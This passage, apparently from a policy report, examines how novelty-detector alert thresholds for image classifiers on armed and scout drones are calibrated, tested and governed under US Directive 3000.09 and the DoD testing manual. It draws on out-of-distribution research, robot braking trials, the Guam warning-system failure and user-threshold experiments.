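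A threshold based on known vehicles alone can't guarantee the minimum rate of recognising unknown ones that Turnbaugh's later framework let the user demand.

### Errors on familiar vehicles

Even a detector that caught every novelty would miss some wrong labels. A network can mistake a tank for a howitzer even though it has trained on both, and a novelty detector isn't designed to flag familiar objects.

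Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how often a perfect novelty detector would miss a network's errors. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they simulated the detector by flagging exactly those images. They did this for two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's wrong answers, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, or when an attacker had altered them to fool the network.

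Guérin and colleagues found that the perfect detector also rejected many correct answers when images were altered. Rainey and colleagues later found the same with radar images. One network in the Guérin study classified 94% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and 80% after the researchers doubled the brightness. Nobody can say for certain whether the brighter photographs count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a detector by whether it catches wrong answers.

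That is a sensible goal for a classifier's monitor, though it requires labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes. It also suggests an easy improvement to calibration, which is to remove the few training images that the network itself gets wrong (127 out of 50,000 in one case), because they are poor examples of safe inputs. When Guérin and colleagues did this before fitting one simple monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at 68%. That monitor had no adjustable threshold, but they expected removing these images to help in choosing a threshold for monitors that have one.

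### Tuning against threats

Developers can also add examples of problem images to the familiar ones and choose the threshold that handles the mixture best. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the problems met in use differ from the examples. Several of them had worked on the study of perfect detectors, and they again measured success by whether the detector rejected the network's wrong answers and accepted its correct ones.

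The study built 24 monitors from three image collections, two network designs and four scoring methods. It tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time: three collections of new objects, three kinds of image damage (brightening, blurring and pixelation) and three kinds of deliberate attack. For each threat, it chose the threshold on each of four tuning sets. The smallest set held only familiar images. The second added examples of the threat being tested, the third added examples of the other eight threats instead, and the fourth included all of these. The final test always used separate images.

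Choosing a "best" threshold requires a measure of what is best. They began with F1, a common measure that combines the share of wrong answers rejected with the share of rejections that are justified. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold that maximised F1 rejected every test image. The cause was a lopsided mixture of right and wrong answers in the tuning sets, so they evened it out by repeating examples from the smaller group. They also tried a second measure, the g-mean:

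g-mean = √(share of wrong answers rejected × share of correct answers accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct answers, so its g-mean is zero. In practice, monitors set using the adjusted F1 missed fewer errors but rejected more correct answers than those set using the g-mean.

Tuning on examples of the real threat alone gave the best thresholds under both measures. Adding examples of the eight other threats made the thresholds worse. When the tuning set contained those eight, including the real threat as well made no significant difference, because its examples were too small a share of the set to shift the threshold much.

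For a developer who doesn't know the threat, adding the other threats to the familiar images helped when the researchers tuned with F1 and hurt when they tuned with the g-mean. They then compared the better version of each approach. Familiar images alone, tuned with the g-mean, did better when scored by g-mean, and the two approaches did not differ significantly when scored by F1. The researchers therefore advised these developers to use only familiar images.

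One case suggests why the extra threats can do harm. Some threats barely change an image but make the network fail, while others change it a lot and leave the answer correct. Mixing them spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers. In this case, the threshold chosen using F1 rejected too much, and the one chosen using the g-mean rejected too little. Dang and colleagues thought a narrower group of threats, chosen after a safety analysis of the system, might work better, but they left that for later research.

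They also tried the customary threshold, which accepts 95% of correct answers. It scored worse on both balanced measures than tuning with the g-mean, whichever tuning set they used. It also caught fewer errors, though it accepted more correct answers, as it was designed to do.

This is good evidence that 95% is a poor general-purpose setting, but a balanced measure isn't neutral either. The g-mean ignores the base rate and gives equal weight to proportional changes in the two shares. In the toy model, it puts the threshold at 1.0, halfway between the curves, whether a miss leads to a wrong report or a death.

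Developers can also tune the threshold on familiar images by using the network's mistakes on them instead of taking a percentile. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, a 2025 paper on arc welding, sets the threshold where the score best separates the model's correct predictions from its errors on validation data, and treats inputs that score above it as potentially unfamiliar. A developer of a vehicle detector could do the same without collecting images of unfamiliar vehicles such as harvesters. But the threshold would then reflect errors among familiar vehicles, such as mistaking a howitzer for a tank, and harvesters might score quite differently.

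### Withholding known classes

More recent work creates novel examples from the training data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), from the defence and aerospace company RTX and from Yale University, point out that realistic novel examples can be costly, sensitive or impossible to collect. They also found that the ranking of leading detectors could change depending on which standard set of novel examples they used for tuning.

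One method withholds some of the known classes at random, trains a fresh copy of the network on the rest and treats images of the withheld classes as unfamiliar. It repeats this with other random choices, so for a vehicle classifier, one copy might be trained without the T-72 and another without the BTR-70. It then chooses the detector settings that work best on average across all the copies and applies them to the original network, which was trained on every known class.

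These settings are parameters of the novelty score, such as how many neighbours to compare or how strongly to limit large values inside the network. Mondal and colleagues chose them to maximise the area under the ROC curve. This choice raises the curve, but someone still has to choose a point on it.

Researchers compared tuning on withheld classes with tuning on random noise or on familiar images with small adversarial changes, which are easier to obtain than real novelties. For the two detectors with the most parameters (three and seven), withheld classes gave the best results on 10 of 12 combinations of familiar and novel images in the smaller benchmarks. The substitutes sometimes failed badly. After tuning on noise, the seven-parameter detector separated handwritten digits from a hundred classes of familiar photographs with an area under the curve of 0.52, hardly better than guessing.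 Tuning on withheld classes raised that to 0.79. Single-parameter detectors had less to gain, and their results were mixed.

Tuning on novelties that the benchmark's designers had picked for tuning often worked slightly better still, but this is possible only when someone has already found suitable examples. Most of the extra computation in withholding classes goes into training the additional networks. The experiments with ten classes used 50 splits, and Mondal and colleagues say that the amount of computation could become a problem for larger models.

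A developer could use the same copies to estimate a miss rate to report alongside the nuisance-alert rate. This would involve setting each copy's threshold at the 95th percentile and counting how many images of the withheld vehicle it fails to flag. The estimate would cover only military vehicles filmed by the same cameras on the same ranges, though, and a harvester in a wheat field may be easier or harder to notice than a T-72.

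### One threshold for many kinds of vehicle

A 5% nuisance-alert rate is an average, and the rates for individual classes can be far from it. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) set a single threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the acceptance rate for each class. They tested a network that recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign. With a common confidence-type score, the detector accepted every image of some signs but only 76% of the images of another. With a nearest-neighbour score, it accepted only 33% of the images of the worst sign, so about two-thirds of them set off nuisance alerts.

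The average also changes with the mix of traffic. Suppose a detector flags 2% of howitzers and 10% of army trucks. If the calibration images are five-eighths howitzers and three-eighths trucks, it flags 5% of them overall. The same detector would flag 9.2% of vehicles on a supply road where nine in ten are trucks, and 2.8% around an artillery position where nine in ten are howitzers. Guarrera and colleagues also warned that an attacker could exploit this unevenness by flooding a system with the kinds of familiar objects it tends to flag, which in this example would be trucks.

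When one class dominates the calibration set, the detector can wrongly flag uncommon classes most often. If the set holds 950 trucks and 50 howitzers, a threshold that accepts 95% of the images could, in the extreme case, accept every truck and flag every howitzer. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, a 2026 paper on drug testing, reports a milder case with tissue images. A threshold that accepted 99% of familiar scores rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities, which the system was meant to find.

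Both papers address this with a separate threshold for each class. The developer groups the calibration images by the label the network gives them and sets each group's threshold at the 95th percentile of its novelty scores. In use, the detector applies the threshold for the label the network assigns, so a vehicle labelled "howitzer" is judged against the calibration images that received the same label. With this method, the acceptance rates for the 43 traffic signs all fell between 93% and 95%. When Guarrera and colleagues repeatedly changed the mix of classes in another collection, the nuisance-alert rate stayed close to 5%.

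The developers considered the increase in misses small enough to be well worth accepting. It was small in many of their tests. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, average misses with the confidence-type score rose from 39% to 42%, and for a set of a hundred classes they fell slightly. But they rose from 57% to 65% for a network with a thousand classes, and from 49% to 61% for traffic signs with the nearest-neighbour score. On a strike, an increase that large could outweigh the benefit of more even nuisance alerts.

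Separate thresholds also require enough images of every class, as Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 images of a rare launcher, the top 5% is one image, so a single odd photograph sets the threshold. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) found that whether a detector wrongly flags a familiar image depends on how common the image's class was in training, so a developer can't safely use a common class's threshold for a rare one.

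Boxes can also be grouped by similar size, as Lee and colleagues do. Their ranking method shows exactly what a percentile guarantees. Suppose a group has 99 set-aside boxes. If a new box is also familiar and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores. With fewer than 19 set-aside boxes, the new box has more than a 5% chance of ranking first, so a detector held to the 5% limit could never flag anything in that group.

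The guarantee lapses if the conditions change, and it can also lapse if the detector changes. Some detectors keep learning after deployment by adding the strangest inputs they receive to a stored collection of novelties. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes how this goes wrong when novelties are rare and arrive in bursts. During a long stretch of familiar inputs, the detector stores the strangest of them as novelties and then becomes more likely to flag others like them. In the worst conditions tested, the area under the ROC curve was 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates, and the nuisance-alert rate no longer had any fixed relation to the rate its developers had set.

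### A threshold on a moving robot

Calibration with stored images does not test whether the detector raises a flag in time. A flag is useful only if it arrives before the robot hits the obstacle or the drone releases its weapon.

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put a novelty detector on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a Raspberry Pi computer. Clear lanes counted as familiar and blocked lanes as unfamiliar. The researchers set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the familiar scores, so the detector would flag about one in five pictures of a clear lane. A single flag stopped the robot. They then drove it 40 times towards an obstacle 70 cm ahead.

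The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs and hit the obstacle in the other 5. The median stopping distance was 14.5 cm. In all 40 runs, the camera captured at least one picture that scored above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle, but in the five collisions the result came too late. The detector typically needed about half a second per picture, whereas just before the collisions it took between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds.

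Yuhas and colleagues then used the recorded scores to simulate other thresholds. A lower threshold would have stopped the robot further from the obstacle on average, because pictures taken at a greater distance scored high enough to trigger a stop. It would also have stopped the robot more often when the obstacle was still too far away to matter. They note that at a threshold of zero the robot would avoid all collisions by never moving. A higher threshold would have stopped the robot closer to the obstacle, making a collision more likely if the calculation was slow.

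So the threshold was partly compensating for a slow computer. The other settings were tested only in simulation, using the recorded runs, but the relation is likely to hold for anything that moves towards what it is looking at. A threshold that works at one speed may be too high at twice that speed, and the percentile does not show this.

Two of the researchers, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), later designed the detector and the system it protects together in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*. Both programs share one small computer, so giving the detector more time makes it more accurate but leaves less time for the braking software. Yuhas and Easwaran model risk as a combination of the severity and frequency of failures, and choose the settings of both programs to reduce it. In their example, the risk fell by 42.3% with no extra computing resources.

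### The case for leaving the choice to developers

Much of this work cannot be done in the field. A novelty score has no natural unit, so a threshold of 1.5 can mean something quite different after the developer retrains the network. Only someone with the calibration images can work out the equivalent new threshold, see that one class of truck causes most of the nuisance alerts, or notice that the on-board computer takes a second too long. Testers also examine the setting chosen before delivery, so a crew that changes it may end up with a detector whose error rates nobody has measured.

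The argument is strongest when a system has one job. An emergency brake responds to every flag in the same way, and its designers can estimate how severe a collision would be, so Yuhas and Easwaran could build severity into the design. A drone may fly a patrol in the morning and a strike in the afternoon. Its developer doesn't know which mission it will fly, what traffic it will meet or whether an operator will be free to look at the flagged pictures.

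The two missions from the previous section give an idea of how much harm that ignorance does. The table uses the same assumptions and the same unit of harm, nuisance alerts per 1,000 vehicles.

| How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | Cost on patrol | Cost on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of familiar scores | 1.64 | 194 | 3,662 |
| Highest g-mean | 1.00 | 219 | 1,742 |
| Expected-cost rule for the mission | 1.45 or −0.16 | 189 | 706 |

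On the patrol, the customary default is almost as good as the calculated threshold, so a commander would gain little by changing it. On the strike, the default costs more than five times as much as the calculated threshold, because the drone would treat 7 of the 20 unfamiliar vehicles as familiar. Sending every picture to an operator, with no detector, would cost 980. The developer's test on familiar images would give the same 5% nuisance-alert rate before either flight.

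## What testers can certify when the threshold can change

Independent testers run a detector on both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles, so they can measure the misses that a developer's calibration leaves out. They report both error rates at the threshold they tested. Those rates no longer apply if a commander later moves the threshold, so testers can either certify a single threshold, which must then stay fixed, or certify a range. Measuring the error rates across a range takes little extra work, but testing what the drone and its crew do after a flag takes much more.

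### Reusing one set of scores

A novelty score does not depend on the threshold, so testers who record every vehicle's score can evaluate any threshold later without another flight. They count the familiar vehicles that scored above it (nuisance alerts) and the unfamiliar ones that did not (misses). In the toy model from the earlier sections, a test with 1,000 familiar and 200 unfamiliar vehicles would produce about 74 nuisance alerts and 58 misses at the patrol's threshold of 1.45. At the strike's threshold of −0.16, the same recordings would give about 564 nuisance alerts and 3 misses.

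The drone has to log every score. If it records only the vehicles it flags, testers can work out the effect of raising the threshold but not of lowering it.

Raising the threshold never reduces misses and never increases nuisance alerts, so testers can set limits for a whole range of thresholds by measuring misses at the top and nuisance alerts at the bottom. But the limits are weak when the range is wide. For all thresholds from −0.16 to 1.45, testers could promise only that the detector misses no more than about 29% of unfamiliar vehicles and flags no more than about 56% of familiar ones. A commander planning a strike needs the miss rate at the threshold chosen for that strike, so a useful certificate would list the error rates at each threshold or give each type of mission its own range.

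### How many unfamiliar vehicles a test needs

Suppose a strike requires a detector that misses at most 1.5% of unfamiliar vehicles. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers find the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because a detector with a higher miss rate would miss at least one vehicle more than 95% of the time. That value is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of 1.5%, testers therefore need about 200 unfamiliar vehicles, and the detector has to flag all of them.

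A detector that only just meets the requirement has about a 5% chance of flagging 200 vehicles in a row and passing this test. To pass four times out of five, a detector would need a true miss rate of about 0.1%. A longer test can allow one miss in about 315 vehicles, or two in about 420.

Testers can also use the recorded scores to choose the threshold, setting it just below the lowest score among the 200 unfamiliar vehicles. They can then be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1.5%, even though they chose the threshold after seeing the scores. The miss rate could exceed 1.5% only if none of the 200 vehicles came from the lowest-scoring 1.5% of all unfamiliar vehicles, and the chance of that is again about 5%. In a larger test they can set the threshold a few places up from the lowest score. The next table shows typical results in the toy model.

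| Unfamiliar vehicles tested | Misses allowed | Highest threshold certified | Nuisance alerts per 1,000 familiar vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −0.70 | 758 |
| 2,000 | 20 | −0.31 | 622 |
| 20,000 | about 270 | −0.21 | 583 |
| Unlimited | 1.5% | −0.17 | 568 |

Every row uses the same detector. With only 200 test vehicles, the testers have to leave such a wide margin that three-quarters of familiar vehicles set off an alert. Testing more vehicles lets them certify a higher threshold, so the crew gets fewer nuisance alerts.

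A small test can even leave testers with no setting they can approve. Suppose the crew can cope with alerts on at most 60% of familiar vehicles. Thresholds between −0.25 and −0.17 would meet both that limit and the 1.5% limit on misses. But testers with 200 unfamiliar vehicles can't certify a threshold much above −0.70, and thresholds that low would produce more alerts than the crew can handle.

The vehicles also have to differ from one another. Suppose testers film ten unfamiliar vehicles 20 times each, and a detector that misses a vehicle once will always miss it. The 200 images then count as only ten independent trials, and a perfect result shows only that the miss rate is below 26%. Few testers are likely to have 200 kinds of unfamiliar vehicle, so they may turn to simulated images. A detector can give these high novelty scores for the wrong reason, as happened with the noise-free radar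 images in the study by Rainey and colleagues.

### The whole curve of nuisance alerts

Familiar vehicles are easier to find, and a result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, after three statisticians, covers every threshold at once. For n independent scores and 95% confidence, the margin of error is

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n).

With 1,000 familiar vehicles, the true nuisance-alert rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured rate at all thresholds simultaneously, whatever the distribution of the scores. A commander can therefore choose any threshold after seeing the measured curve and still rely on that margin.

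If the testers name a single threshold in advance, the same 1,000 vehicles give a narrower margin, about 1.4 percentage points when the rate is near 5%. Matching that margin along the whole curve would take roughly 10,000 vehicles.

The inequality is much less useful for rare misses. With 200 unfamiliar vehicles the margin is 9.6 points, so even a test with no misses at a given threshold could not rule out a miss rate of 9%. Testers would need more than 8,000 unfamiliar vehicles to support a figure of 1.5% this way. As a compromise, they could offer only three settings and make each claim at 98.3% confidence, which keeps the chance of any error among the three claims to 5%. The 1.5% claim would then need about 270 unfamiliar vehicles with no misses, instead of 200 for a single setting.

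Both calculations assume that the vehicles on the mission resemble those in the test. If dust on the lens adds half a point to every familiar score, the nuisance-alert rate at the patrol's threshold rises from 7% to 17%, far outside the 4.3-point margin. If the strange vehicles on the road have scores centred on 1 instead of 2, 12% of them go undetected at the strike's threshold. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in which vehicles were drawn for the test, so if the test left out harvesters, testing more vehicles of the same kinds wouldn't fix the problem.

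### Testing what follows a flag

Recorded scores show which vehicles the detector would flag, but not how well the crew would deal with the alerts. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 vehicles in two hours and an operator takes ten seconds to check each flagged picture. A picture arrives about every 84 seconds on average on the patrol and about every 13 seconds on the strike. If the alerts come at random, the average picture waits less than a second for the operator on the patrol and about 19 seconds on the strike. The wait is nearly thirty times as long on the strike, even though there are less than seven times as many alerts.

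Even that calculation assumes that the operator always takes ten seconds and stays equally careful, and only a test with real crews could establish whether that is true. Testers also need to check, at the higher alert rate, the radio link, the display and the drone's behaviour while it waits.

Old recordings are also a poor guide once a flag changes what the drone does. If the drone breaks off and circles, it then sees different vehicles from different angles than those in the recording. Recordings were enough for the small robot used by Yuhas and colleagues because a flag only stopped it. For an armed drone with an operator, a recording is reliable only until the first moment when the new threshold would have changed whether the detector raised a flag.

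Testers also need live runs at several thresholds, because the crew's performance may not change steadily with the threshold as misses and nuisance alerts do. A crew might respond quickly when alerts are constant and badly when they are rare, or do worst somewhere in between, so testers can't assume that trying the two ends of the range is enough. Three thresholds, four kinds of light and three speeds make 36 combinations. Twelve carefully chosen runs can include every pairing of threshold with light, threshold with speed and light with speed, but they could still miss a fault that appears only with one particular combination of all three.

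The best argument for a menu of fixed thresholds instead of a continuous dial is that testers can run a live test at every setting on the menu, which they can't do for every position on a dial. They can measure error rates almost as easily for a dial as for a menu.

### Which US rules are in force

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego,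 who warned that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians.

The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggested changes to it. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, said the US government had not published a new version by late September. There was still no report of one by the start of December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

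International rules may not add much. Tan, summarising a Washington Post story, reports that US and Russian diplomats heavily edited a United Nations text on autonomous weapons in September. The provisions they removed included requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably.

### Whether a new threshold counts as a change

Directive 3000.09 has no rule on settings that users can adjust in the field. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a scout drone with the same novelty detector.

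A Department of Defense directive requires appropriate testing of any changes made to the armed drone after initial operational testing, the main test under realistic conditions. This testing must check that the changes haven't degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees such tests, can order additional testing of "each new or revised operating state". The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system".

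A threshold is a variable, and its value is arguably part of the system's status. Taken literally, the definition makes every setting a separate operating state, so a dial that runs from −0.16 to 1.45 in steps of 0.01 would have 162 states. On a more practical reading, a range covered by the initial tests contains no new states, and moving the threshold within it is ordinary use.

The practical reading fits better with the instructions to combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or function. They must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification. A commander would comply only if the threshold stayed within the tested range. But the text doesn't settle the question, so a programme that wants an adjustable threshold would be wise to get the Director's agreement before the tests begin.

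Changing what a flag does is more serious than changing how often flags occur. Under the directive, changes to a system's "state transition matrix", which describes how it can move from one operating state to another, may require new operational tests of the whole system. A lower threshold makes the drone switch more often from attacking to waiting for an operator, whereas changing the flag's effect so that it sends the drone home adds a new transition.

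The military organisation that owns the weapon has to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. The start of the harvest could be such a change, even if nobody has changed the threshold.

### Who approves a new setting, and what commanders learn

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Adjusting the threshold within a range they had already seen would probably not require new approval. Using a drone for strikes when they had approved it only for base defense might, regardless of its threshold. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive does not assign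 anyone to approve routine threshold changes.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. They may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and the Department of Defense states that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific group. An order to attack any howitzer on the road would therefore not make the drone semi-autonomous. The drone is semi-autonomous if an operator approves each howitzer, but autonomous if it refers flagged vehicles to an operator and attacks unflagged howitzers by itself.

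That classification is the same at every threshold, although the threshold determines how much the operator sees. In the toy model, about 9% of vehicles go to the operator at the patrol's threshold and 57% at the strike's. But an operating procedure can change a weapon's category without changing its abilities. For example, Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly count as autonomous, according to Just Security. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator has to make the final decision on whether to engage, so the drones are reportedly run as semi-autonomous.

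The directive requires training that lets commanders and operators understand how the weapon's autonomy works and its limits in realistic conditions. The display must also give "transparent feedback on system status". Since the directive defines an operating state by the system's status, one can reasonably argue that the display must show the current threshold. The directive does not require the display to show the error rates measured at that threshold, which a commander would find more useful than a threshold value such as 1.45.

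The directive sets no pass mark for those rates either. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. This definition allows for the trade-off behind any threshold but does not specify the acceptable level. One of the department's under secretaries oversees research priorities that include establishing minimum levels of risk and reliability, though the directive gives no figures for them.

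The United States has defended similar vagueness elsewhere. According to Just Security, a 2016 US statement explained that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately imprecise because the right level varies with the environment. Acceptable error rates may also vary with the environment, but testers still need a specific rate to test against.

### The testing manual

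The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives more detailed instructions. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, focusing on supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers. Like the directive, it has no specific rule on adjustable settings.

The manual requires testers to have an independent test set that the developers never see, with both familiar and out-of-distribution samples. The samples may be real or synthetic, and the set should grow over time. If testers record the novelty scores, they can use this set to measure misses and nuisance alerts at any threshold. The manual also requires them to gather evidence of performance across the full "operational space". If users can adjust the threshold, its range is arguably part of that space, though the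 manual doesn't mention settings as an example.

The rules for tuning apply less well to a threshold. Developers use a validation set to adjust hyperparameters, which the manual defines as parameters that control the learning process. A novelty threshold usually takes effect after learning ends, so it isn't a hyperparameter in that sense. Developers could still set it on the validation images, but the manual contains no instruction to do so or to explain their choice.

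The reporting rules have a similar gap. Test plans must include model cards, short documents that describe a model's capabilities, limitations and performance, along with measures such as precision and recall. For a novelty detector, precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar vehicles it flags) both change with the threshold.

| Setting, with 2% of vehicles unfamiliar | Recall | Precision |
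|---|---|---|
| Patrol, threshold 1.45 | 71% | 16% |
| Strike, threshold −0.16 | 98% | 3% |

A card with only one of these rows could badly mislead a commander who used the other setting. The manual does not require the card to state the threshold or give figures for other thresholds, but a programme could easily add both.

Whether a new threshold leads to new tests depends largely on the programme manager, the official in charge of developing and buying the system. The Department of Defense makes this person responsible for a plan that includes the criteria for retesting after fielding. The plan could require new tests when the threshold moves outside the certified range, but not when it moves within that range. It could also require them after any software update that alters the scores. According to the manual, compressing a model to fit another platform may affect the model, which is a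 reason to record the scores on the computer that will fly.

The manual covers crews in more detail than thresholds. It requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Those results could easily differ between a crew that gets an alert every 84 seconds and one that gets an alert every 13 seconds. A programme that tested crews at only one setting would have little evidence of how they would perform at the others.

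### Should testers choose the threshold?

Testers have a good claim to choose the threshold themselves. They have seen how the detector performs on images the developers never had, and they have less reason than a manufacturer to favour a setting that makes the product look good. They can also compare settings calmly, weeks before a mission. If they then fix the threshold, every result in their report, including the crew trials, applies to the weapon used on the mission.

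Testers assemble the vehicles on which they test the detector, and to measure misses at all, they include far more unfamiliar ones than a drone is likely to meet. In a test with 1,000 familiar and 200 unfamiliar vehicles, about 17% are unfamiliar. Even if the test data were excellent and the testers knew that a miss on patrol is as bad as 20 nuisance alerts, they would set the threshold at 0.31 if they chose the one that minimized total harm on their own test set. On a road where 2% of vehicles are unfamiliar, the errors at that setting would be as bad as 390 nuisance alerts per 1,000 vehicles, compared with 189 at the best threshold and 400 with no detector, so the setting would be almost useless on the mission.

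Testers could correct for this if they knew the expected base rate, but they would need a new threshold for each road, season and task. Choosing those thresholds would mean making mission-planning decisions with less information than mission planners normally have.

Testers' knowledge is better suited to setting the limits of the threshold's range. They can establish that the evidence supports a miss rate of at most 1.5% up to a threshold of −0.70, that the crew trials went badly when alerts came more often than every ten seconds, or that no setting meets both requirements. A commander can't discover any of this in the field and shouldn't be able to overrule it by moving a slider. Enforcing the limits in the drone's software is a separate design problem.

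Even the limits of the range depend on a judgment that testers cannot make from their data. To calculate the top of the range, they need to know how many misses are acceptable, and neither the directive nor the manual gives a figure. If they choose 1.5%, then at a base rate of 2% they are treating a miss as about 500 times as bad as a nuisance alert. With only 200 unfamiliar vehicles to test, they certify a threshold so low that it would be the best choice only if a miss were nearly 1,500 times as bad.

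## How well people in the field choose alert thresholds

Commanders are better placed than developers or testers to estimate a mission's base rate and how serious each error would be, but they may still set the threshold badly. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) concluded that users often cannot identify the best setting for an alarm, so they are unlikely to choose an adequate one. They gave two reasons: users react strongly to false alerts, which makes the right setting harder for them to determine, and the information users need is difficult to collect.

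### What a crew learns from its own alerts

A crew sees every nuisance alert, because each one arrives as a picture to check. The crew learns that the detector missed something only if later evidence reveals it, such as when a ground patrol finds a harvester where the drone reported a howitzer.

In the patrol example from the cost calculations, a miss is as bad as 20 nuisance alerts and the best threshold is 1.45. If one miss in 20 is discovered, a crew hears of about one miss for every 3,400 vehicles it passes, and deals with nearly 250 nuisance alerts in that time. More than a third of crews will hear of no misses in that many vehicles.

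If the crew applies the cost formula correctly but counts only the misses it hears about, it will estimate the cost of a miss as 1 instead of 20 and get a threshold of 2.95.

| Per 1,000 vehicles | Threshold 1.45 | Threshold 2.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance alerts | 72 | 1.6 |
| Misses | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Misses the crew hears about | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Harm as the crew counts it | 78 | 18 |
| Actual harm | 189 | 333 |

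The crew's count shows that the new setting has cut the harm by about three-quarters, but the actual harm has risen by about that much. The crew has reasoned correctly from what it knows, and if it also strongly disliked false alerts, it would set the threshold even higher. In this model, a crew that hears of only one in every 20 misses sets its threshold 1.5 higher on any mission than if it heard of them all. On the strike, that would raise the harm from 706 to about 2,600.

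Something similar happened with an air-traffic warning system on Guam, which was meant to alert controllers when an aircraft flew dangerously low. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a document from the US crash investigation, the system produced so many nuisance alerts that in February 1995 officials temporarily restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which turned it off in practically all of Guam's airspace. Evaluators noted that July that the alerts were inhibited, but new software kept the same setting in April 1996.

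On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 crashed while approaching the airport, and the warning system gave no alert. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Investigators mainly blamed the flight crew but listed the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor. The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that still gave about 18 nuisance alerts a day. It also inspected 23 other sites from the air and found another inhibited area, in South Carolina, that nobody had known about.

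### Experiments with adjustable thresholds

Researchers can give people in a laboratory all the information that a crew lacks. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010), 72 industrial engineering students acted as quality inspectors. A simulated detector marked each product red for faulty or green for intact, and the students used the colour alone to decide whether to make the product or discard it. They chose the detector's threshold and could change it after every ten products.

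The screen displayed the exact share of faulty products, either 15% or 85%, and the penalty for each kind of error. In half of the batches, students lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in the other half the penalties were reversed. After each decision, the students learned whether they had been right. They could earn up to about $7, depending on their scores.

Botzer and colleagues measured each threshold as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the quantity on the left side of the cost rule. The students moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Reversing the penalties should have moved the threshold by about 1.7, but on average they moved it by less than 0.5. Changing the share of faulty products should have moved it by 3.5, but they moved it by 1.9. They lost 10 points per product, whereas using the best thresholds and always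 following the alerts would have lost them about 5.

A second experiment, with 57 students, compared the two kinds of change. Starting from the same batch, the researchers changed either the share of faulty products or the penalties, by amounts chosen so that students should have lowered the threshold by 2.6 in both cases. The group that could see how often the detector's red and green marks would be correct at each threshold lowered it by 2.9 when the share of faults changed, but by only 0.9 when the penalties changed.

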